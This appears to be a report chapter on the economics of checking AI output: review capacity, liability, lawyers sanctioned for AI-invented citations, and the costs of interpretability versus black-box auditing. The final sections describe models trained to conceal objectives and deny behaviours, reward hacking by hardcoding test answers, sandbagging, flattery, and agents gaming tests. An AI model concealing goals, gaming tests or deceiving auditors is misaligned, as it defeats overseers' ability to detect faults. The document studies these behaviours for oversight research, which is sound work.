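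Hiring more reviewers only postpones overload if the workload keeps growing. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes must stay within the reviewers' capacity. If that workload grows by 30% a year, an illustrative figure, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito proposes limiting submissions instead, by measuring the burden of each one with features anyone can count, such as pages and references, and capping the total that reviewers accept. The theory isn't calibrated to any real institution.

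Some evidence supports both parts of the problem. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

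Unlike a patent office, which has to accept the applications people send it, an ordinary firm decides how much AI output to produce. If its reviewers fall behind, its managers have chosen to let that happen.

### Knowing which outputs to check

Reviewers could work much faster if they knew where the errors were likely to be. Suppose the AI gets 0.5% of outputs wrong. It marks a tenth of its outputs as doubtful, and these contain 90% of the errors. The error rate among the marked outputs is then 4.5%. The bonus needed to make someone check them falls from $400 to about $44, and the firm pays it on only a tenth of the work.

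*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tests how much of this saving current tools can deliver. It covers six kinds of document work common in financial services, such as extracting terms from a fund prospectus or reconciling balances. It runs each task on four AI models in three configurations. The first only does the task. The second must also cite a source passage, state its confidence and decline when the document gives no answer. The third does all of this and then checks its own work. The study runs each of the 72 combinations three times.

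Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the kind of test a firm might use in a demonstration, which requires only one correct run on one case. Only 32 also met the study's production standard, which requires 99% accuracy, identical results on repeated runs, citations that exist and a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones. One model did about as well as chance at judging whether a set of balances reconciled, and it gave the correct discrepancy far less often, but it would have impressed a steering committee that saw it tested only on a document it happened to get right.

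Ahuja measures the burden of review by how much of the output a person must inspect to keep the remaining errors below 1%. The reviewer starts with the answers in which the tool is least confident. Ahuja sets the cut-off using half of the cases and tests it on the other half, as a firm would if it used a pilot to set its policy.

| Configuration | Share to review | Combinations that kept errors below 1% | Time per run |
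|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| With self-checking | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The fall from 100% to 49% is substantial, and it adds only about two seconds per run. But the 100% comes from Ahuja's assumption that, without a confidence score, a reviewer has no way to choose what to read and must read everything. In practice, a firm would know what kind of task it was. The plain tool made no errors when extracting fixed fields, so a firm that had audited a sample could have left most of that work unreviewed without any confidence score.

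The 49% figure also has weaknesses. In three of 20 combinations, too many errors remained in the unreviewed part. The calculation also treats an error as fixed once a person inspects it, which overstates how reliably reviewers catch errors. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. When the tools summarised real filings, their confidence scores were little better than chance at separating right claims from wrong ones. The study gives firms stronger grounds for measuring the burden of review than for assuming they can safely halve it.

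Self-checking took nearly twice as long as using citations and confidence alone. It slightly reduced the share of outputs to review but did not detectably improve accuracy. Ahuja calls it the only configuration that breaks the error limit, but the difference is one combination out of 20.

One of the study's own answer keys was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers while a third that shared the mistake looked perfect. Ahuja's automated checks all passed, and the error was found only because a result looked implausible.

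### When other people bear the loss

A firm has less reason to check outputs if customers or the public bear part of the cost of its mistakes. Catalini and colleagues argue that this becomes a problem for the whole economy as AI agents take on longer tasks. The first popular AI products produced outputs that people could judge in seconds, such as images and short pieces of code. With longer tasks, the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of human checking, so more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

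Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into deploying unverified agents. If checking adds $5 to the cost of an answer and customers can't tell whether anyone checked it, a careful firm will lose business to a careless one. Skipping the checks then makes sense for each firm, but the hidden errors add up to a risk for everyone. As a remedy, Catalini and colleagues favour making firms liable for the harm they cause, including rare disasters.

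Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives a more complicated answer. In this model, firms give computing capacity A to AI agents, which may divert an amount b from useful work to a task that only looks like success, such as gaming a performance test. Each agent chooses b to maximise

m(X) × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here Π is the firm's profit, f(b) is the agent's reward for apparent success, and m(X) is the share of income that people can expect to keep. This share falls as total diversion X rises, because diversion makes a disaster that hits every firm more likely. Each firm takes that risk as given, although all of them contribute to it.

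Market prices partly limit how much capacity AI agents divert from useful work. When agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they hire less and wages fall. Lower wages make further useful AI work more profitable, and because the agents put some weight on profit, they divert less.

The same mechanism reduces the benefit of verification. If every firm spends more on controlling its agents, the agents do more useful work, firms compete for workers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, so the agents resume some of their diversion. Pinter finds that if firms keep the same AI capacity, more verification by all of them does not necessarily make people better off. People can gain if firms instead shift a little spending from capacity to verification.

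The two papers disagree less than they seem to. In both, firms neglect a risk that they impose on one another, and more verification can be worth paying for. They differ mainly on what limits verification. For Catalini and colleagues, the limit is expert human time, and output can look successful without doing what anyone wanted. Pinter's firms can buy verification, and an agent's diversion reduces its owner's output, which gives the owner a private reason to prevent it. The offset through wages also requires that the supply of labour is fixed and that AI agents respond to profits.

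That last requirement limits the objection. When a clerk approves a chatbot's summary without reading it, no AI agent is adjusting its behaviour to wages, so Pinter's argument gives little reason to think that the clerk's employer is checking enough. The argument is more relevant to autonomous agents that control large budgets. Neither paper measures how far real firms fall short of adequate checking. Pinter obtained rough values for the model by asking AI systems for plausible numbers, which illustrate the mechanism but aren't evidence about actual firms.

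### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers keep filing documents that cite cases an AI invented, even though legal practice should be a favourable setting for checking. Anyone with a legal database can find out whether a case exists, the opposing side has a reason to check, and the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it. Courts can also impose penalties much larger than the fee for the work.

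The best-known early sanction for filing AI-fabricated citations was a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. In December 2025 it held about 712 decisions, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States.

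Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 465, more than twice the 2025 total. Canada shows a similar pattern, with 7 decisions in 2024, 87 in 2025 and 74 in the first half of 2026, according to sud.ua's *Canadian Lawyer Fined $31,000 for Fabricated AI Court Precedents*.

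These counts don't measure how often lawyers skip the check. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings go unchallenged, and opponents and judges have become more alert. If lawyers' use of AI more than doubled in 2026, the share of AI-assisted filings that led to a decision may have fallen. The database also includes warnings, and 885 of the American entries involve people who represented themselves. These people have no licence to lose and may find a citation harder to check.

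Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that sanctions have led lawyers to check AI-written briefs because the penalty for not checking outweighs the effort. But the legal evidence consists of a sanction and a standing order from 2023, which show that courts demanded checking, not whether lawyers complied. Most may well have done so, but the later cases show that many did not.

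For many lawyers, the expected penalty may be too small to justify checking. Suppose that checking a brief takes $600 of a lawyer's time, that an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing an invented case, and that somebody notices an invented case half the time. The penalty must then exceed $600/(0.1 × 0.5) = $12,000 to make checking worthwhile. Only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a payment above $1, and Vaquill puts the median among those at $3,000. As in the contracting paradox, but with a fine in place of a bonus, better AI would make checking harder to motivate. If it cut the chance of an invented case to 1%, the necessary penalty would rise to $120,000, more than the largest American figure in the database, $110,204.

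Besides financial penalties, lawyers can face suspension and lose clients. One federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practice before it for six months. But the time saved can also be worth much more than $600. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives a hypothetical example of research that takes ten hours by hand and returns 25 citations when an AI does it. Checking that each case exists and supports the argument could take eight hours, which would cut the time saved from ten hours to two at most.

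Lawyers still need to check the output of tools built for them. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues found that leading legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). At those rates, checking should be worthwhile even when penalties are modest.

Some cases are hard to explain by small penalties. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, 14 of the 60 cases that a New York lawyer cited did not exist. His reply to the court's demand for an explanation contained another false citation, and so did his next brief. He had run the original brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions*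 (2026). A low chance of detection can't explain his behaviour, because by the second filing he must have known that the court would look closely. Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* reports the judge's finding that he "was not dissuaded by court orders or the threat of sanctions".

An Illinois case shows that a firm can require lawyers to check AI output and still file a brief that nobody has checked properly. The firm, which had about 440 lawyers, required anyone who used AI in a brief to review the output meticulously. A partner used ChatGPT without doing this, knowing that other partners would review the brief. They did, but the lead lawyer didn't consider checking the cases part of his final review. He told the court that one of 58 citations was false. The other side found fourteen cases that did not support the claims made for them.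 In December 2025 the court ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and the partner $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. Another court had already sanctioned the same partner for at least 12 invalid citations.

Several reviewers can provide less protection than one, because each has less reason to check if they expect a colleague to find the error. A firm that merely adds another signature may make this worse. It would do better to name the person who has to open each cited case.

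Judges also face a trade-off when they set penalties, because leniency encourages people to admit mistakes and correct the record but weakens the incentive to check in the first place. An Oregon appeals court has set fines of $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. One lawyer would have owed at least $16,500, but the judges capped his fine at $10,000, partly because he had acknowledged the need for new office procedures, according to Law & Crime's *Court gives attorney record fine for error-filled brief 'fabricated' by AI*. Other courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had been candid.

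### Liability and insurance

Most businesses have no judge reading their work. Liability can do a similar job by making the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI, pay when an output harms someone. In the running example, a deployer will not pay $5 for a check if it bears only $200 of each $1,000 loss, but it will if it has to compensate the victim in full.

This requires victims to notice the harm, trace it to the AI output and bring a claim. If only one in five does so, the deployer again expects to pay just $200 per error. The law can correct for this by raising damages, but a small company can't pay more than it owns. A company with assets of $1 million has little financial reason to spend more on preventing a $100 million loss than a $1 million one.

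Liability also has to reach the person who decides whether to check. If the firm pays and the reviewer doesn't, the firm's incentive won't affect the outputs until the firm solves the contracting paradox. In *Flycatcher*, for example, the client lost its case because of what its lawyer did.

Insurance helps with losses too large for one company, but it can again leave the deployer with little reason to check. In the example, where 2% of answers are wrong, the deployer can expect claims of $20 per answer without checks and $4 with them. An insurer that could see the checking would offer a discount of up to $16 per answer, which is more than the $5 that checking costs. If the insurer can't see it and charges everyone the same, a fully insured deployer saves $5 per answer by skipping the checks. The insurer therefore needs a way to verify that the deployer is checking, such as auditing samples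 or planting errors, and it should leave the deployer to pay part of each loss.

Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will increasingly sell outcomes with a guarantee attached, and that being able to price and absorb the risk of failure will become a competitive advantage. A supplier that pays for its own errors has a reason to find them before the customer does. Customers can also treat the guarantee as evidence of quality that they could not easily check themselves.

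Shared models make this risk harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will rarely see more than 20. If all the firms rely on the same model and a single flaw would hit them all, the expected cost is still $10 million, but it now comes from a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. A $20 million reserve would almost always cover the independent losses, but the shared flaw would bankrupt the insurer and leave the firms uninsured when they all needed to claim.

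## What does interpretability research cost?

Before interpretability researchers can explain anything a model does, they have to record its activity, store it, train other networks on it and label the features those networks extract. They can then trace a particular computation and test their explanation of it.

A published example shows where the effort goes. Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weights model from Google, is asked to complete the sentence "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". It might get to Austin directly, because the two cities often appear together in text, or first work out that Dallas is in Texas. Both routes give the same answer. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from five organisations, reports that the model uses both at once. Finding this out took the researchers fairly little effort, but only because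 another team had already done the earlier stages of the work.

### Recording the activity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Researchers record these activations while running the model on a large body of text. This uses processor time, which grows with the size of the model and the amount of text. Studying a larger model also tends to require more text, because the model represents more concepts and researchers need more examples to tell them apart.

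*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, recorded 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weights model with a trillion parameters. At 100 tokens per second, the job would have taken almost a year. Goodfire saved time by having the model process existing text rather than generate new text, because a model can process many tokens at once but generates them one at a time. It also adapted software that companies use to serve models to customers at high speed. A machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs) handled 14,000 tokens per second, and ten such machines finished the job in six hours.

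That is 480 GPU-hours, or $1,440 at an assumed rental price of $3 per hour. The figure excludes the cost of the engineers, which was probably far higher. Serving software merges and splits texts to keep the processors busy, so Goodfire had to write code to match each activation to its token. It also had to write code to move the data to disk without slowing the model down.

### Storing and shuffling it

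The space needed to store activations is the number of tokens, multiplied by the amount of numbers in each activation, the bytes per number, and the number of places in the model where researchers record. An activation in Gemma 2 2B holds 2,304 numbers. At 4 bytes each, 8 billion tokens take up about 74 terabytes for one place in one layer. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) recorded three places in each of the 26 layers, which comes to more than 5,000 terabytes for this small model.

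Gemma Scope is a set of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models and released publicly. The team saved about 22 petabytes of activations for the project. They calculated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as regenerating it once by rerunning the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of storage for the successor project, which covers all five sizes of Gemma 3.

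Interpretability research can require processing a lot of data, even for a toy model. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) reports that the team had 100 terabytes of training data by the time of a 2023 study of a model with one layer and 512 neurons. The team had to shuffle the data because the autoencoder might otherwise have learned patterns from the order of the text. They first split the shuffling among many jobs, each of which read all the data and wrote out its own share of the shuffled result. This initially took hours but later took days.

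In the replacement, each job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into 100 piles. The matching piles from all the jobs form a smaller set, which the next pass shuffles in the same way. If a job can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, three passes are enough for 100 terabytes. They read 300 terabytes in total, whereas 100 jobs using the old method would have read 10,000.

Some of this effort may have been unnecessary. *The Circuits Research Landscape* reports that training without shuffling was less stable but made little difference to the final result. Its experiments used small models, so a laboratory working at a larger scale might still want to shuffle. For researchers outside the big companies, storage is often the tighter limit. The activations from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, recorded over a billion tokens, fill more than 130 terabytes, and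 cloud providers charge heavily to move that much data out. Most researchers therefore keep a small buffer of recent activations and refill it as they go.

### Training the autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder first compares each activation with every feature it has, and sets most of the results to zero. It then tries to rebuild the activation from the few features that remain. Training reduces two things at once:

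loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × (number of active features)

A higher λ gives a simpler description and a less accurate reconstruction.

According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), training compute is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, as long as the size of the activations and the number processed in each step stay the same. This is because every activation is compared with every feature. With 1,000 features and 10 activations there are 10,000 comparisons, and doubling both gives 40,000.

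Anthropic gave 200,000 training steps as a reasonable default, with up to 4,096 activations per step, or up to about 819 million in total. Comparing each of those activations with every feature in an autoencoder with 131,072 features would take 107 trillion comparisons. In Gemma Scope, the smallest autoencoders have about 16,000 features and trained on 4 billion tokens, while the largest have about a million features and trained on 16 billion tokens. For the same layer of the same model, the largest needs 64 × 4 = 256 times as much compute as the smallest.

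Programmers can avoid some of this work because most features are inactive at any moment. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes how to skip the multiplications that involve inactive features, which in theory makes training up to six times more efficient. The first comparison with every feature still has to run in full because nobody knows in advance which features will be active.

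In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training one autoencoder for a language model took about 24 hours on a single GPU, or about $72 at the same assumed price. A comprehensive set takes far more compute. Gemma Scope has more than 400 autoencoders in its main release, and over 2,000 counting the versions with different values of λ. To build it, Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI had needed to train GPT-3, its largest model in 2020.

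Training one network across many layers is even more expensive. Some computations spread over several layers, so researchers also build cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a component's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature can contribute to its own layer and every later one. An 18-layer model therefore needs 171 sets of output weights, compared with 18 for separate transcoders, and a 36-layer model needs 666.

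In the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) skipped inactive features so that the computation for cross-layer transcoders grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They also started from autoencoders they had already trained on single layers. The number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers, so they had to spread the weights over many processors. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, they built networks that cover four selected layers.

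### Labelling the features

The trained features have no names, so to interpret one, a researcher needs to see examples of text that activate it strongly and others that activate it weakly. To find these examples for several million features, Anthropic searched 100 million tokens, and soon had to split the search among many machines.

Someone then has to read the examples to label each feature. Gemma Scope contains more than 30 million features. At one minute per feature, one person would need 500,000 hours to label them all, or about 250 working years.

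Language models now do much of this work. In the method that McDougall and colleagues use, a model reads some passages that activate a feature and some that don't, and writes a label explaining the difference. A model then receives the label with a shuffled list of passages and has to pick out those that activate the feature. If it does well, the label gets a high score. The cost now grows with the number of features and the price of running the labelling model, and depends much less on human time.

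A high score shows that the label predicts when the feature is active, but not what the model uses the feature for. A feature labelled "Texas" might have no effect on the answer to the Dallas question, and researchers have to do further work to find out.

### Tracing one answer and testing the explanation

*Circuit Tracing* (2025), from Anthropic, replaces parts of a model with transcoders so that researchers can follow its steps. For a given prompt, the software calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, producing an attribution graph. For the Dallas prompt, the graph showed Texas features leading to features that promote the word "Austin", as well as a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

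People still have to make sense of the graph by grouping related features, finding the important paths and discarding the rest. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Anthropic said at the time that a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would keep one person busy for about a year and a half. Current models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, so tracing a realistic task could take much more work.

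A graph also explains the model's behavior on only one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Researchers have to compare many graphs to find the general method, and in 2025 *The Circuits Research Landscape* still listed automating that comparison as future work.

The last stage is to test the explanation by changing features and checking how the model's output changes. If the Texas features matter, switching them off should make "Austin" less likely. In one study of a small Llama model, changing features that track where a clause ends affected how the model continued the fragment "Because the suspect changed the file", which could be followed by "he was arrested" or "was discarded".

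Each test is another run of the model, so the compute is modest. Testing 20 features at three settings on 50 prompts takes 3,000 short runs. Choosing a fair comparison is harder, since almost any large change to a model's activity will affect its output. In an early experiment on a four-layer model, Anthropic switched features off or doubled them and compared the effect with other changes of the same size. The features influenced the output significantly more than chance would predict, though Anthropic called the results preliminary.

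### How much the reconstruction loses

These methods also lose accuracy, because an autoencoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly. Researchers who study its features are therefore studying an approximation. To test how much the errors matter, they replace the model's original activations with the reconstructions and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They often report the result as the share of loss recovered, where 100% means the model predicts as well as before and 0% means it predicts as badly as if they had deleted the activations.

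Anthropic's 2024 figures for a four-layer model show that simpler descriptions, which are easier to read, are less faithful. The autoencoder recovered 95.7% of the loss with about 82 active features per token, 90.4% with 33, and 83.9% with 9.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because they are measured against deleting a layer's activity, which can wreck a model. If a model's loss is 3 and deletion raises it to 10, an autoencoder that recovers 90% of the difference still leaves the loss at 3.7. Loss is logarithmic, so an increase of 0.7 means the model gives the correct next token about half the probability it did before.

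More features reduce the error but raise the training cost described above. A larger autoencoder may also use its extra features to split one concept into finer variants, and still miss other concepts. The errors also vary with the text. Gemma Scope's autoencoders did best on formulaic mathematics and worst on a multilingual collection, probably because most of their training text was in English.

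Even basic measurements depend on which activations researchers exclude. Developers often filter out the few that are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a set of autoencoders called Qwen Scope, whose developers had filtered out large activations without specifying the exact threshold, so the paper had to try three. Both Gemma Scope papers say that the field has no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality, which makes it hard to tell how much spending twice as much on compute would improve one.

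The losses are larger for a whole computation because errors accumulate from layer to layer. The biggest replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* matched the original model's next token on only 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' notes on the paper. Researchers correct for this on each prompt by adding the missing activity back as "error nodes", which keep the graph accurate but explain nothing. In one test on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model than GPT-3, about 72% of the influence on the output led back to the words of the prompt, and the other 28% came from error nodes. *The Circuits Research Landscape* says that in many cases there are so many error nodes that researchers can't trace the important paths at all.

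The same GPT-2 experiment shows that a replacement model can imitate the original more closely without explaining it better. Further training cut a standard measure of the difference between the two models' predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but the explained share of the influence fell slightly, from 72.3% to 70.5%.

An explanation can also be complete and wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) trained transcoders on an artificial model whose true workings were known. The transcoders sometimes replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps that gave the same answers. In the Dallas example, the equivalent mistake would be to show only the shortcut when the model had gone through Texas. The usual penalty on active features can encourage this mistake because a one-step account uses fewer features. The evidence from real language models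 is still preliminary, but a researcher who saves time by trusting a tidy graph may be accepting another unchecked output.

### What open tools have made cheaper

The team that traced the Dallas prompt used transcoders that Gemma Scope had already provided for Gemma 2 2B, so it did not have to record or store 8 billion tokens. Anyone can download these transcoders. In May 2025 Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a software library that makes attribution graphs for open-weights models and lets users change features and see the effect. Neuronpedia, a public website, runs the library for people who have no GPUs, and users had made more than 7,000 graphs there by the time *The Circuits Research Landscape* came out.

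Later researchers can build on the same investment for different purposes. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares new kinds of autoencoder with Gemma Scope's. Some of the new ones were trained on about 50 million tokens, while Gemma Scope's were trained on billions. A university group would have struggled to pay for that comparison if it had needed to train both sets itself.

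Sharing interpretability tools reduces only the cost of building them. Suppose a set of autoencoders costs $2 million to build, and each study using it costs another $10,000, mostly for researchers' time. One team doing one study would spend $2.01 million. If 200 teams shared the autoencoders and did one study each, the cost per study would fall to $20,000. With 1,000 teams it would be $12,000, and more sharing could save at most another $2,000 per study. At that point, automating the reading of graphs would reduce costs more than releasing more free tools, because most of the remaining cost is researchers' time.

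Skilled people were also scarce when these methods were being developed. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that perhaps 50 people in the world worked full time on reverse-engineering neural networks, 17 of them on its own team. Two months later the team had 18 members and was looking to hire at least five senior engineers. The field has grown since, but a free autoencoder won't help a regulator or a small firm much if nobody there can interpret its features.

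Some of this investment can be reused when a model changes. Lieberum and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 worked almost as well on the conversational version as autoencoders trained specifically for it. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues adapted autoencoders trained on the base models to the conversational models instead of training new ones from scratch. But the move from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 required a new set, 16 months after the first. A developer that replaces its model every few months would have to train new sets much more often.

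Outsiders can share these costs mainly for open-weights models, since the developer of a closed model may have little reason to publish the tools it builds for itself. (Whether separate teams working on the same model find the same features is a question for the section on replication.)

### Covering a whole frontier model

The cost of applying these methods to an entire frontier model is not publicly known. It can't be estimated from Goodfire's $1,440, which covers recording one layer and excludes the autoencoder, the labels and all the human work.

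Goodfire's 3 billion activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression. At that rate, storing activations for the same amount of text from three places in each layer of a hypothetical 60-layer model of similar size would take roughly 6 petabytes. With 8 billion tokens, as in much of Gemma Scope, it would take about 16 petabytes. Google DeepMind stored 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2, so I doubt that disk space is what stops a large developer from storing this much.

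The compute is much harder to estimate because nobody knows how many features such a model needs. If a million per layer were enough, training would cost a tenth as much as with 10 million, or less, since more features usually require longer training. Cross-layer transcoders would add to the uncertainty. For 60 layers they need 1,830 sets of output weights, about eleven times as many as for 18 layers.

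It is also unclear what covering a model would mean. Training autoencoders on every layer is a large but finite job, which a company that can train a frontier model can probably afford. Explaining everything the model might do would never end, because people can always write another prompt. Since each short prompt takes a few hours to explain, even a developer with unlimited GPUs would have to choose which behaviours were worth tracing. That choice depends on whether cheaper checks would have found the same problems.

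## What does interpretability add to cheaper ways of checking?

Developers can look for faults in a model without studying its internals. They can question it, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, or search the data they trained it on. An interpretability method is worth using when it finds something these checks would miss, or finds it with fewer resources.

An interpretability study that finds 40% of faults adds nothing if questioning the model would have found the same ones, so we can't tell from a method's success rate alone whether it adds anything to other checks.

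### The auditing game

To measure how often a method finds faults, researchers need models whose faults they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developers want. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

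The game doesn't isolate what interpretability contributed. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that uses no evidence from inside the model. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, and a model trained to hide something in its answers may still reveal it when writing as the user. Four teams are also a very small sample. If each had only an even chance of succeeding, at least three would succeed 31% of the time.

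Running more auditing games with human teams would be a slow way to learn what interpretability adds. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that auditors differ in skill and that nobody can play the same game twice, because they would already know the answer. To learn what a tool adds, researchers have to give it to some auditors and withhold it from others who are otherwise identical, which they can do with AI agents.

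### Replacing the teams with AI agents

In 2025 Anthropic set its agents the same challenge, with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its internals. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fix on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time, so repeated attempts could produce this gain even if no agent were a better auditor. That would take more computing and some way to recognise the right answer.

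Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning. This is better evidence for interpretability than the human game provides, but it comes from one model, which Anthropic had also used while developing the agents, so the success rates may be too high. Another of its agents found seven of ten planted behaviours just by holding hundreds of conversations with the models, although a person then had to review many transcripts.

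A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes an activation in words. According to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that quotes Anthropic's research page, an auditing agent succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials without the tool and in 12% to 15% with it. The agent could not search the training data, which would have been another way to find the answer.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on many more models, 56 in all. They trained each one, a version of the open-weights model Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. They then trained every model to deny its behaviour. One model in each pair was trained only on examples of good denials, while the other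 was also penalised for confessing.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, investigated each test model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times on each test model with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set.

| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
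|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and getting the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and writing the start of the model's answer for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, and transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, and steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use no evidence from model internals. Much of their success came from a helper model that wrote many varied prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the three tools did no better than chat alone.

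The five internal tools helped only on some models. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training in denial, but made almost no difference on the corresponding models that had learned from conversations. On the models penalized for confessing, the internal tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 percentage points for one group and 3.8 for the other.

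Extra information can make an auditing agent worse, partly because it can send the agent after faults that don't exist. Models steered toward honesty often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent investigated those confessions instead of the models' real faults. Even accurate evidence may not help if the agent can't turn it into a hypothesis. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the test cases' expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder gave the agent a good clue by picking out features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

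The sparse autoencoder did better on some models that were sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with the autoencoder, and in 15 when the helper model wrote openings for the answers. A developer who had already used that cheaper tool would therefore have gained little from the autoencoder.

AuditBench is the best public comparison of these methods, but it only partly shows what interpretability adds. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent one tool at a time alongside chat. They didn't test whether an internal tool finds behaviours that the best black-box tools miss, and a tool with a low overall success rate might still find them. For example, transcripts from another auditing agent lowered the average success rate, but raised successes on models that defer to mistaken users from 17 of 64 runs to 41. The comparison also doesn't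 control for the extra computing that the helper model needs.

The models are also artificial. Their narrow training leaves traces that researchers can read fairly easily from the models' internals, which should have favoured the tools that examine internals. It also favoured the winning method, because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when given raw text to continue. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

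The ranking could change if the model being audited sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms in tests. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a separate auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to identify such models. This result supports giving auditors the weights, but not necessarily using interpretability, since an auditor with the weights can also retrain the model and see whether its scores improve.

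### Probes as the cheap case

A probe costs so little to run that it can be worthwhile even if it finds few extra problems. To build one for harmful intent, researchers record the model's activations on requests that they have labelled as harmful or harmless, and fit a weight w for each number a in the activation. For a new request, the probe calculates

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

where b is a constant, and flags the request if the score is above a threshold.

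The model already computes the activation to answer. In Gemma 2 2B, where an activation holds 2,304 numbers, the probe adds about 4,600 arithmetic operations per token. Running the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, or at least 4 billion per token, so the probe adds about a millionth to the computation. Having a second model of the same size read the text would roughly double the computation. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

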